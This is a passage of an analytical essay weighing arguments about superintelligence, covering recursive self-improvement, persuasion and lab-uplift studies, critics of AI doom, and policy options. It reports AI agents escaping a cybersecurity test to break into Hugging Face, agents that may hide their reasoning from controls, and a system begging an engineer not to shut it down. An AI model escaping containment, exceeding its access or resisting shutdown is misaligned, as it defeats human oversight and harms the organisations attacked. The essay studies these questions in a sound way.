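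*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum essay, raises a different objection: humans and chimpanzees are a single example, and we should also compare other pairs of animals that differ in intelligence. Some pairs don't fit the rule that more intelligence brings more power. Gorillas are smarter than rats, but rats have spread over most of the world and gorillas haven't. A defender of the comparison can fairly answer that gorillas lack the one ability that mattered, which is accumulating knowledge, but this gives up the general rule. Someone who fears a smarter machine then has to explain what would give it power, as culture did for humans.

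### A brilliant scientist in many copies

Steven Byrnes argues that AI could outthink people without any higher kind of thought. He supposes that engineers will eventually write software that does what the mathematician John von Neumann's brain did, and run it 100 times faster, so that it does a century of thinking in a year. Its owners could also copy it in moments and let each copy learn a different trade. A thousand copies at that speed would do 100,000 years of thinking every year.

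Nobody has such software, and a thousand copies would need a great many computers. The copies would also think alike, so they may all overlook a mistake that von Neumann would have overlooked, while a thousand different scientists would probably include one who noticed it.

Companies already use AI's speed and its ability to be copied, though on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found an unusual DNA pattern in viruses, which might belong to a new gene-editing system. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database, picked out 3,500 enzymes and cut the list to the 20 most interesting. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

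Those agents worked for a total of 19,950 hours. Even if the scientist needed three months, they would have worked only about 500 hours. The comparison is loose, since the agents may have spent much of their time waiting for the database, but it suggests that they finished early because there were so many of them, not because each was quick. If computing is cheap enough, running many copies can make up for a lot of inefficiency.

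Anthropic's researchers haven't determined what the DNA does, and an outside geneticist told the reporters that the results so far don't demonstrate gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude heavily in his doctoral research in Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding.

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" say that examples like these show speed, memory and copies only improving familiar kinds of thinking. They see no evidence of a kind of thought that humans couldn't follow, and they argue that an expert can explain anything to a willing learner who has enough time. They still expect danger, because a badly designed system that runs a power grid at electronic speed could do enormous damage before anyone noticed, even if humans could follow its reasoning.

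Byrnes could agree with nearly all of this, because his argument depends only on the machine's equipment. The dispute still affects what people could do about such a machine. If its thinking is of a familiar kind, people can check it, and a government can count, tax or switch off the equipment. But people may not have "enough time" to check it. A committee that can follow each step of an argument still can't finish in a year if the argument takes a century to read.

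### The part that does not speed up

Thinking is only part of most projects. Suppose a drug company's project takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the other 80 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.8 days. The whole project then takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

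| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 100 times faster | Whole project, if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 4.8 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 16.8 times faster | 20 times faster |
| 99% | 50.3 times faster | 100 times faster |

The drug company would only raise its speedup from 4.8 times to 5 times by replacing a very fast AI with an infinitely fast one. It would gain far more by finding a way to grow cells in ten days. In other work, the slow part might be a furnace that has to cool, a trial that follows patients for five years, or an official who has to sign a permit. A machine trying to gain power over people would face similar delays whenever it needed a factory built or a person to do something for it.

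The calculation is less reassuring if the AI can change the slow part. Better planning might replace ten experiments with two. With enough laboratories, copies of the AI could also run a thousand projects side by side, each at 4.8 times the old speed. Even if furnaces still cooled at the usual rate, a country whose weapons designers worked 4.8 times as fast, doing 24 years of work in five, would worry its neighbours.

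So the size of the slow part matters more than how fast the machine thinks, and that size differs from field to field. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. The slow part is smaller in research on AI itself, because most of that work happens on computers.

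### Machines that help to build better machines

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion", but new ideas also become harder to find. If a machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor but the next improvement takes twice as much research, that improvement will take just as long as the last one.

In an invented example, researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their methods, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last. How long each later doubling takes depends on how much the earlier ones speed up the research.

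| Each doubling makes research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times faster | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 28.4 months |
| 2 times faster | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times faster | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |

AI helps to improve AI in all three rows, but progress speeds up only in the last, where each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit into 60 months, which is Good's intelligence explosion in mathematical form. A real machine would reach some physical limit before it could keep doubling indefinitely.

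Economists have tried to measure which row we are in. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term in their title where they can, because people use it for everything from any technology that helps to improve itself to AI that builds its successors alone. They ask instead whether progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. In their model, it would if

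r × g × 6.5 > 1

- r measures how well research pays off. It is the growth in the efficiency of AI methods divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set r at 1.
- g is the proportional increase in research effort that a company gets from a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- 6.5 is the number of index points that a model gains when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient.

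If r is 1, g has to be more than about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, researchers had no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, engineers whom Anthropic surveyed said Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. A 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

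On these numbers, the loop does not yet sustain itself. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably growing. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the later rate would be about 13% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold, but they stress how uncertain their inputs are.

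The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people's own estimates are no more reliable. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even an accurate figure for engineering would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs computers for experiments.

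AI companies have published other figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code isn't the same as more progress, and an AI system may use 50 lines where a person would use ten.
- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is closer to what matters, but Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product.
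- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how much the company uses them, not what it gets in return, and the share may have started out tiny.

All of these point in the same direction, and all come from companies that gain if investors believe them. Outsiders can't check them without data the companies don't publish, such as how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI.

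The loop could also stall for the reason the drug company's project did. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If new ideas need experiments at that scale, a thousand brilliant copies will have to wait for the same chips. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Better AI earns money to buy more chips, but chips need factories and electricity, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

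AI could also get much better at improving AI without becoming as good at everything else. AI is well suited to algorithms and mathematics because a computer can check the answers immediately. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It might produce astonishing proofs while medicine progresses slowly.

The abstract of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, as when companies simply buy more computers. The loop can also begin to sustain itself before anyone sees progress speed up, so a steady trend is weak evidence that the threshold is far away. Several companies that learn from each other can reach the threshold together even when none of them would alone.

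### Changing people's minds

A machine that can't build a factory might persuade someone to build one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled people. The experiments included 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI system that tried to change their minds. Nobody told them which it was.

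The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each at the researchers' expense, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did, while AI shifted them by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters came back after two days of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

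The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed. Before that, it wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 when it was restricted. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This supports the view that "super" describes the equipment, though the distinction may not matter to someone the AI has persuaded.

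In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

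Outside the experiment, few people will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments about policy unless someone pays them. It is therefore doubtful that a machine could persuade a country of something through single conversations, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The fading of the effect matters less if the machine needs to persuade only one person for one afternoon, such as an engineer who is about to shut it down. But she would know she was talking to a machine and would have good reason to distrust it, and the experiments didn't test anyone in her position.

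### Working in a laboratory

Many warnings about AI involve someone using it to make a dangerous virus. Language models score well on written biology tests, but these don't show whether a beginner can follow a model's advice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual filters on dangerous questions turned off. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

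The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit and even some harm. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

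In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations with the models and reported in November that the models had often given wrong advice, for instance about which pieces of DNA to order. This suggests that a lack of skills that can't be learned from text was only part of the problem. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 and weaker evidence about their successors. Only another trial could show whether better advice would have helped more participants finish, or would have brought them sooner to the steps they lacked the manual skill to do.

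Present models also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratories up to a decision and asked for the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step, though a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. This was a company's own test with only 20 tasks, and it counted the laboratory's decision as the right answer. Scientists don't always choose the best experiment, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been good ideas.

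### Breaking into computers

Hacking has few of these obstacles. The work is almost all typing, a failed attempt takes only seconds, and a separate copy of the AI can work on each target. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the persuasion study, also tests how well models can hack. In 2026 it found rapid progress, with the best models completing longer attacks on their own than models from a few months earlier could.

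Such tests usually use simulated systems, which are often easier targets than a well-run company because no staff notice the intruder and shut it out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past a real company's defences. Their break-in is better evidence of power outside a test than any score, even though people regained control.

How much power an intruder gains by breaking into computers depends on what the computers control. An intruder in a bank's systems can move money, but the bank may be able to reverse the transfers. An intruder in a water company's systems might be able to poison a town, unless the valves have to be turned by hand.

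Defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws in their own software, and if they get it first, they may fix many of them before an attack. But fixing a flaw usually takes longer than finding it. A hospital has to test each fix and can't restart all its machines during surgery, so a flaw that AI finds in an hour may stay open for weeks. When attackers and defenders have equally good AI, much of the work that AI can't speed up falls to the defenders.

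## Whether the fear directs attention to the wrong place

Someone can agree that AI might break into a hospital's computers and still think that talk of superintelligence does more harm than good. Critics say the talk makes laboratories reckless, helps AI companies get their way, or draws attention away from people whom AI already hurts. David Chapman has a similar complaint about the mind-like AI of fiction. These objections are about how a belief affects people, so they could be right even if superintelligence were on its way, since even a true warning can get too much attention.

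### Newport and the reckless laboratory

In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to warnings from Anthropic employees that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. He wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He doesn't think larger language models will be nearly enough. He also rejects the idea that the models will work out the rest by improving themselves, which he calls a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

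Newport thinks the belief is dangerous anyway, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. By his account, the break-in at Hugging Face happened because OpenAI took a kind of agent that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran a great many of them with poor containment. He says it did this because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

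Newport's evidence about motives comes from people connected to the companies. He admits that OpenAI, which was planning to sell shares to the public, may also have wanted a good score to impress investors. That motive could have led a company to cut corners even if it had never heard of superintelligence.

Security specialists disagree about how unusual the test was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run such tests for years and that the models had become more capable. Both could be right, because safeguards that contained last year's agents may not contain this year's, and a company should check its safeguards before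 it uses a more capable model. But if Saxe is right, carelessness is only part of the explanation, and the same level of care will be less adequate with each new model.

One of Newport's readers objected that laboratories have to test unsupervised agents, since criminals and hostile states will use them regardless. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify running them with poor containment.

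Newport wants outsiders to intervene because he has given up hope that the laboratories will reform themselves. His position is therefore close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, although he calls what they believe a fairy tale. They want to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building superintelligence because they think it would kill everyone. Newport thinks the companies are chasing something they can't build, and he wants to stop their reckless experiments for that reason. He would let them keep making useful products, and he would leave alone the many kinds of AI that have little to do with language models, such as systems that predict protein shapes.

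### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a more developed alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything, partly because owners had to reorganise their factories around it. They expect people to stay in charge of AI and to govern it mostly by ordinary means, such as safety rules, liability and better computer security. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

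Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more measurements probably won't settle it, because so much depends on what people have yet to do.

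This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that we can relax. Astronomers responded to YR4 by pointing more telescopes at it. Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the evidence will arrive before the asteroid does.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot told to get paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible stole the clips or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never run anything important. The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for this argument because the agents did the damage during a test, when a bad system is supposed to fail harmlessly. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations.

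Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents of 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. AI safety researchers had mostly treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and security practitioners had mostly treated them as negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think each group is partly right. Known methods would have prevented the break-in, and they want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. But they say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that won't be solved without deliberate work. They call for research into better methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes within companies so that staff use them.

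Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities if people invest enough in it. Many alignment researchers expect control to fall behind as agents learn to hide their reasoning. This disagreement is much narrower than the one between those who call the danger a "fairy tale" and those who predict that "everyone dies", and evidence can help settle it. If each new generation of agents escapes more often from the best controls available, Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism will look wrong.

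### Who gains from the warning

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI. He points out that some of the loudest warnings come from people racing to build it. He thinks this makes them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investments, few rules and the right to decide for everyone else. Investors may also forgive a company's losses if they think it is building the last invention people will ever need. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba similarly accuses research institutes close to the industry of helping it spread speculation.

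O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The company's structure was supposed to put humanity before profit, and it failed its first serious test. But people who fear superintelligence can also cite this episode, since it suggests that nobody should rely on an AI company to restrain itself.

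The charge fits some other facts less well. O'Sullivan himself recounts that the idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when there was no AI industry to profit from it. Commercial interest may help explain the idea's spread, but not its origin. The fear has also led to proposals that companies disliked. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped write, would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

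A company that already has a large legal department might still welcome a rule that only firms with a government licence can build powerful AI, because it would face less competition. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such licences partly for that reason. So the charge of commercial interest is more convincing against particular proposals than against the fear in general.

In 2026 some of the warnings went against the obvious interests of the people making them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" (Carl Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for laboratories and countries to cooperate on the pace of development and admit more outside observers. AI companies make money by selling access to their newest models,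 so a slower pace would presumably reduce Anthropic's sales.

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some people think AI leaders want to slow down because they have invested enormous sums in a race that nobody can win. That may be true, but if commercial interest can explain both racing and slowing down, neither is much evidence of whether a warning is sincere.

People also have motives to dismiss the danger. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack essay by oliviahelens, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. An AI company that wants fewer rules benefits if the public thinks the danger is imaginary.

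A speaker's interest in a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. A locksmith gains when people worry about burglars, so it is sensible to check his figures against the police's, but the number of burglars doesn't depend on what he sells. O'Sullivan's argument does justify looking for evidence that the companies don't control, for example through outside audits.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

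O'Sullivan also charges that the fear leaves too little attention for people AI already harms. He describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and content moderators, many of them in poor countries, who look at images of abuse all day to train AI systems to filter such images. The editors of *Nature* had made a similar complaint in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public, quotes and disputes the editorial.

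Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various harms were and how large their impact would be.

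If fear of extinction makes people worry less about other things, people who had just read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much the groups' ratings differed.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
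| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it didn't appear again in June. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of 69 tests would come out significant at the usual 5% level by luck. After a correction for this, both results for existential harm and the first result for present harms remain convincing, but the fall of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual standard. Every group was more worried about present harms than about extinction.

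Reading headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least for a few minutes, and may have made them slightly more worried about AI in general. But people can rate several harms as serious at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space and a minister who spends a day on superintelligence can't also spend it on warehouse workers. To test whether the fear crowds out other concerns in the press and government, researchers would have to count articles, grants and hours of parliamentary time over several years.

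O'Sullivan says President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strictest requirements on very capable models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. His account of the order was out of date, because President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. O'Sullivan also concedes that the EU's AI Act deals with both present harms and possible future ones. One law can therefore cover both, though officials may not enforce both parts equally.

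Some critics who say superintelligence gets too much attention are worried about other disasters that haven't happened yet. Carvalho (2025) complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that superintelligence has overshadowed the risk that human-level AI would concentrate the world economy and destroy democratic institutions. Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, puts extinction by AI on a level with an alien landing and names biological warfare as a real risk instead. These critics may be right about which danger is greater, but the dangers overlap. For example, someone planning a biological attack might use AI.

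*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to politics and society could magnify other threats to humanity's survival. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news would find it harder to respond to a pandemic. If so, work on present harms also reduces the larger risk, and the two concerns compete less than their supporters think.

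Academic writing on existential risk seems to neglect institutions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and articles that barely discussed the subject left 81 peer-reviewed papers. The prevailing picture of AI in them was human-like. A considerable share of the papers connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or moral feeling, and one predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few papers discuss who owns the computers, how much power the large technology companies have, or what governments and the public would do in the meantime.

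That is close to the artificial person of the films, and it is evidence against the claim that only the public thinks this way. But the review by Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and reports, where they say most of the discussion takes place, so it misses most of the arguments that don't assume a conscious machine. They also treat comparing AI with humans, as Turing's test does, as a sign of anthropomorphism, but a researcher can compare a program's exam results with a student's without believing the program is a person.

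### Products that seem to be someone

People easily see machines as persons. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Users credited it with understanding and sympathy it didn't have. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think that current chatbots intensify this effect, because until recently only people could hold a varied and sensible conversation. They compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds, and say that even someone who knows she is talking to a computer may respond as if it had a mind.

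Companies can strengthen this impression by giving a program a name and a voice, letting it remember a user's birthday, and having it write "I" and "I'm so sorry to hear that." These features don't make the program better at tasks such as arithmetic, but they can make it more pleasant to use, and a company that charges a monthly fee has a reason to want customers to feel attached. Ordinary grammar adds to the effect. Freire and colleagues point out that in a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb can lead the reader to imagine a speaker.

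In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Microsoft's AI division, warned against "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has any experiences. He thought developers could build one within two or three years by combining capabilities that already existed or soon would, such as fluent language, long memory, an appealing personality and the ability to set goals. He saw no evidence that AI was conscious, but he feared that many people would believe it was, become dependent on it and campaign for its rights. He urged companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim to have feelings.

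Suleyman's advice has a drawback if he is wrong about consciousness. A system trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any, so its denials would be as uninformative as a chatbot's "I am afraid". People who think some AI system might one day suffer would lose a possible, though poor, source of evidence. Companies could avoid this by leaving out the sympathetic voice and the pet name without training the system to either claim or deny feelings.

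Mistaking a system for a person can do harm even if the system has hardly any power. Suppose a widower spends every evening with a chatbot that imitates his late wife. He stops seeing his friends, and when the company closes the service he grieves a second time. The chatbot needs no ability beyond conversation to cause this harm. By contrast, an agent that breaks into a bank can do harm without anyone mistaking it for a person. It may have no name or voice, and the bank's customers may never learn that it exists.

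The two harms need different remedies. A plainer, less affectionate chatbot might have protected the widower, and limits on which computers an agent can reach would protect the bank, but neither measure would protect both.

There is some overlap. A person who trusts a chatbot as a friend may be easier to persuade, and an engineer may hesitate to switch off a system that begs her not to. Seeing a person in the machine can also confuse people about who is to blame. Khlaaf says that OpenAI benefits from describing its models as having autonomy or intent, because this lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. People do sometimes talk as if the agents were to blame. But OpenAI could be fully responsible for its agents even if they acted on their own in the technical sense, just as the law in many places makes a dog's owner pay for a bite even though the dog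 decided for itself whom to bite.

### What each view would have governments do

American politicians proposed very different laws in 2026. According to Brett Pollak's newsletter, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

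The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July with four cosponsors, is milder. According to MINT Research (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish how they manage risks and to undergo annual audits. Independent organisations licensed by the government would continuously assess the very largest developers. If one of these organisations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and the government could then restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a new finding.

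A person's view of the danger affects which of these measures make sense. Some are useful on either view, but others would reduce one danger and increase the other.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If AI systems could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Expose poor security and harmful products | May find dangerous abilities before release |
| Reports of incidents | Let other companies avoid the same mistake | Give warning while the failures are still small |
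| Limits on what agents may do unsupervised | Reduce the damage from faults and misuse | Give a system with the wrong goal less power |
| Free release of powerful models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Puts the models beyond recall |
| Licences for a few developers | Concentrate power in large companies | Make developers easier to watch |
| A ban on superintelligence | Restricts people on the basis of a speculative risk | Removes the danger if every country complies |

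The first three measures have supporters in nearly every camp. Narayanan and Kapoor list reporting requirements, transparency and whistleblower protection among policies that would help however AI develops. Jack Clark's newsletter describes seven strategies for dealing with superintelligence, including Preparedness, which covers independent evaluation, incident reporting and the capacity to recover from incidents. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before they release it, and he praises unions that demand the right to audit software that manages workers. Newport asks for common-sense safety rules in research.

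Limits on agents are also standard practice in computer security, where engineers give each program only the access it needs for its job. An agent that books flights can have a card with a spending limit and no access to the payroll, and it can wait for a person's approval before buying anything expensive. These limits work the same way whether the danger is a bug, a thief who has taken over the agent or a goal that nobody intended. In all three cases, approval protects less when people get 200 requests a day, because they soon stop reading them.

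Agreement on audits doesn't remove the competition for attention. If a regulator has ten inspectors, it has to decide how many look for discrimination in hiring software and how many test whether a model can break out of a closed network. O'Sullivan's worry about distraction applies more to that decision than to what Hoes and Gilardi measured. Hiring more inspectors would help, and so would letting unions and other outside groups do some of the inspecting.

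The last three measures in the table leave less room for compromise. If a company lets anyone download a powerful model, a small hospital can use it to find flaws in its own software without paying a supplier. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can get all the copies back. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend wide release for now, though they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

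A government could use incident reports to decide when to change its policy, but not if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody would get a second try.
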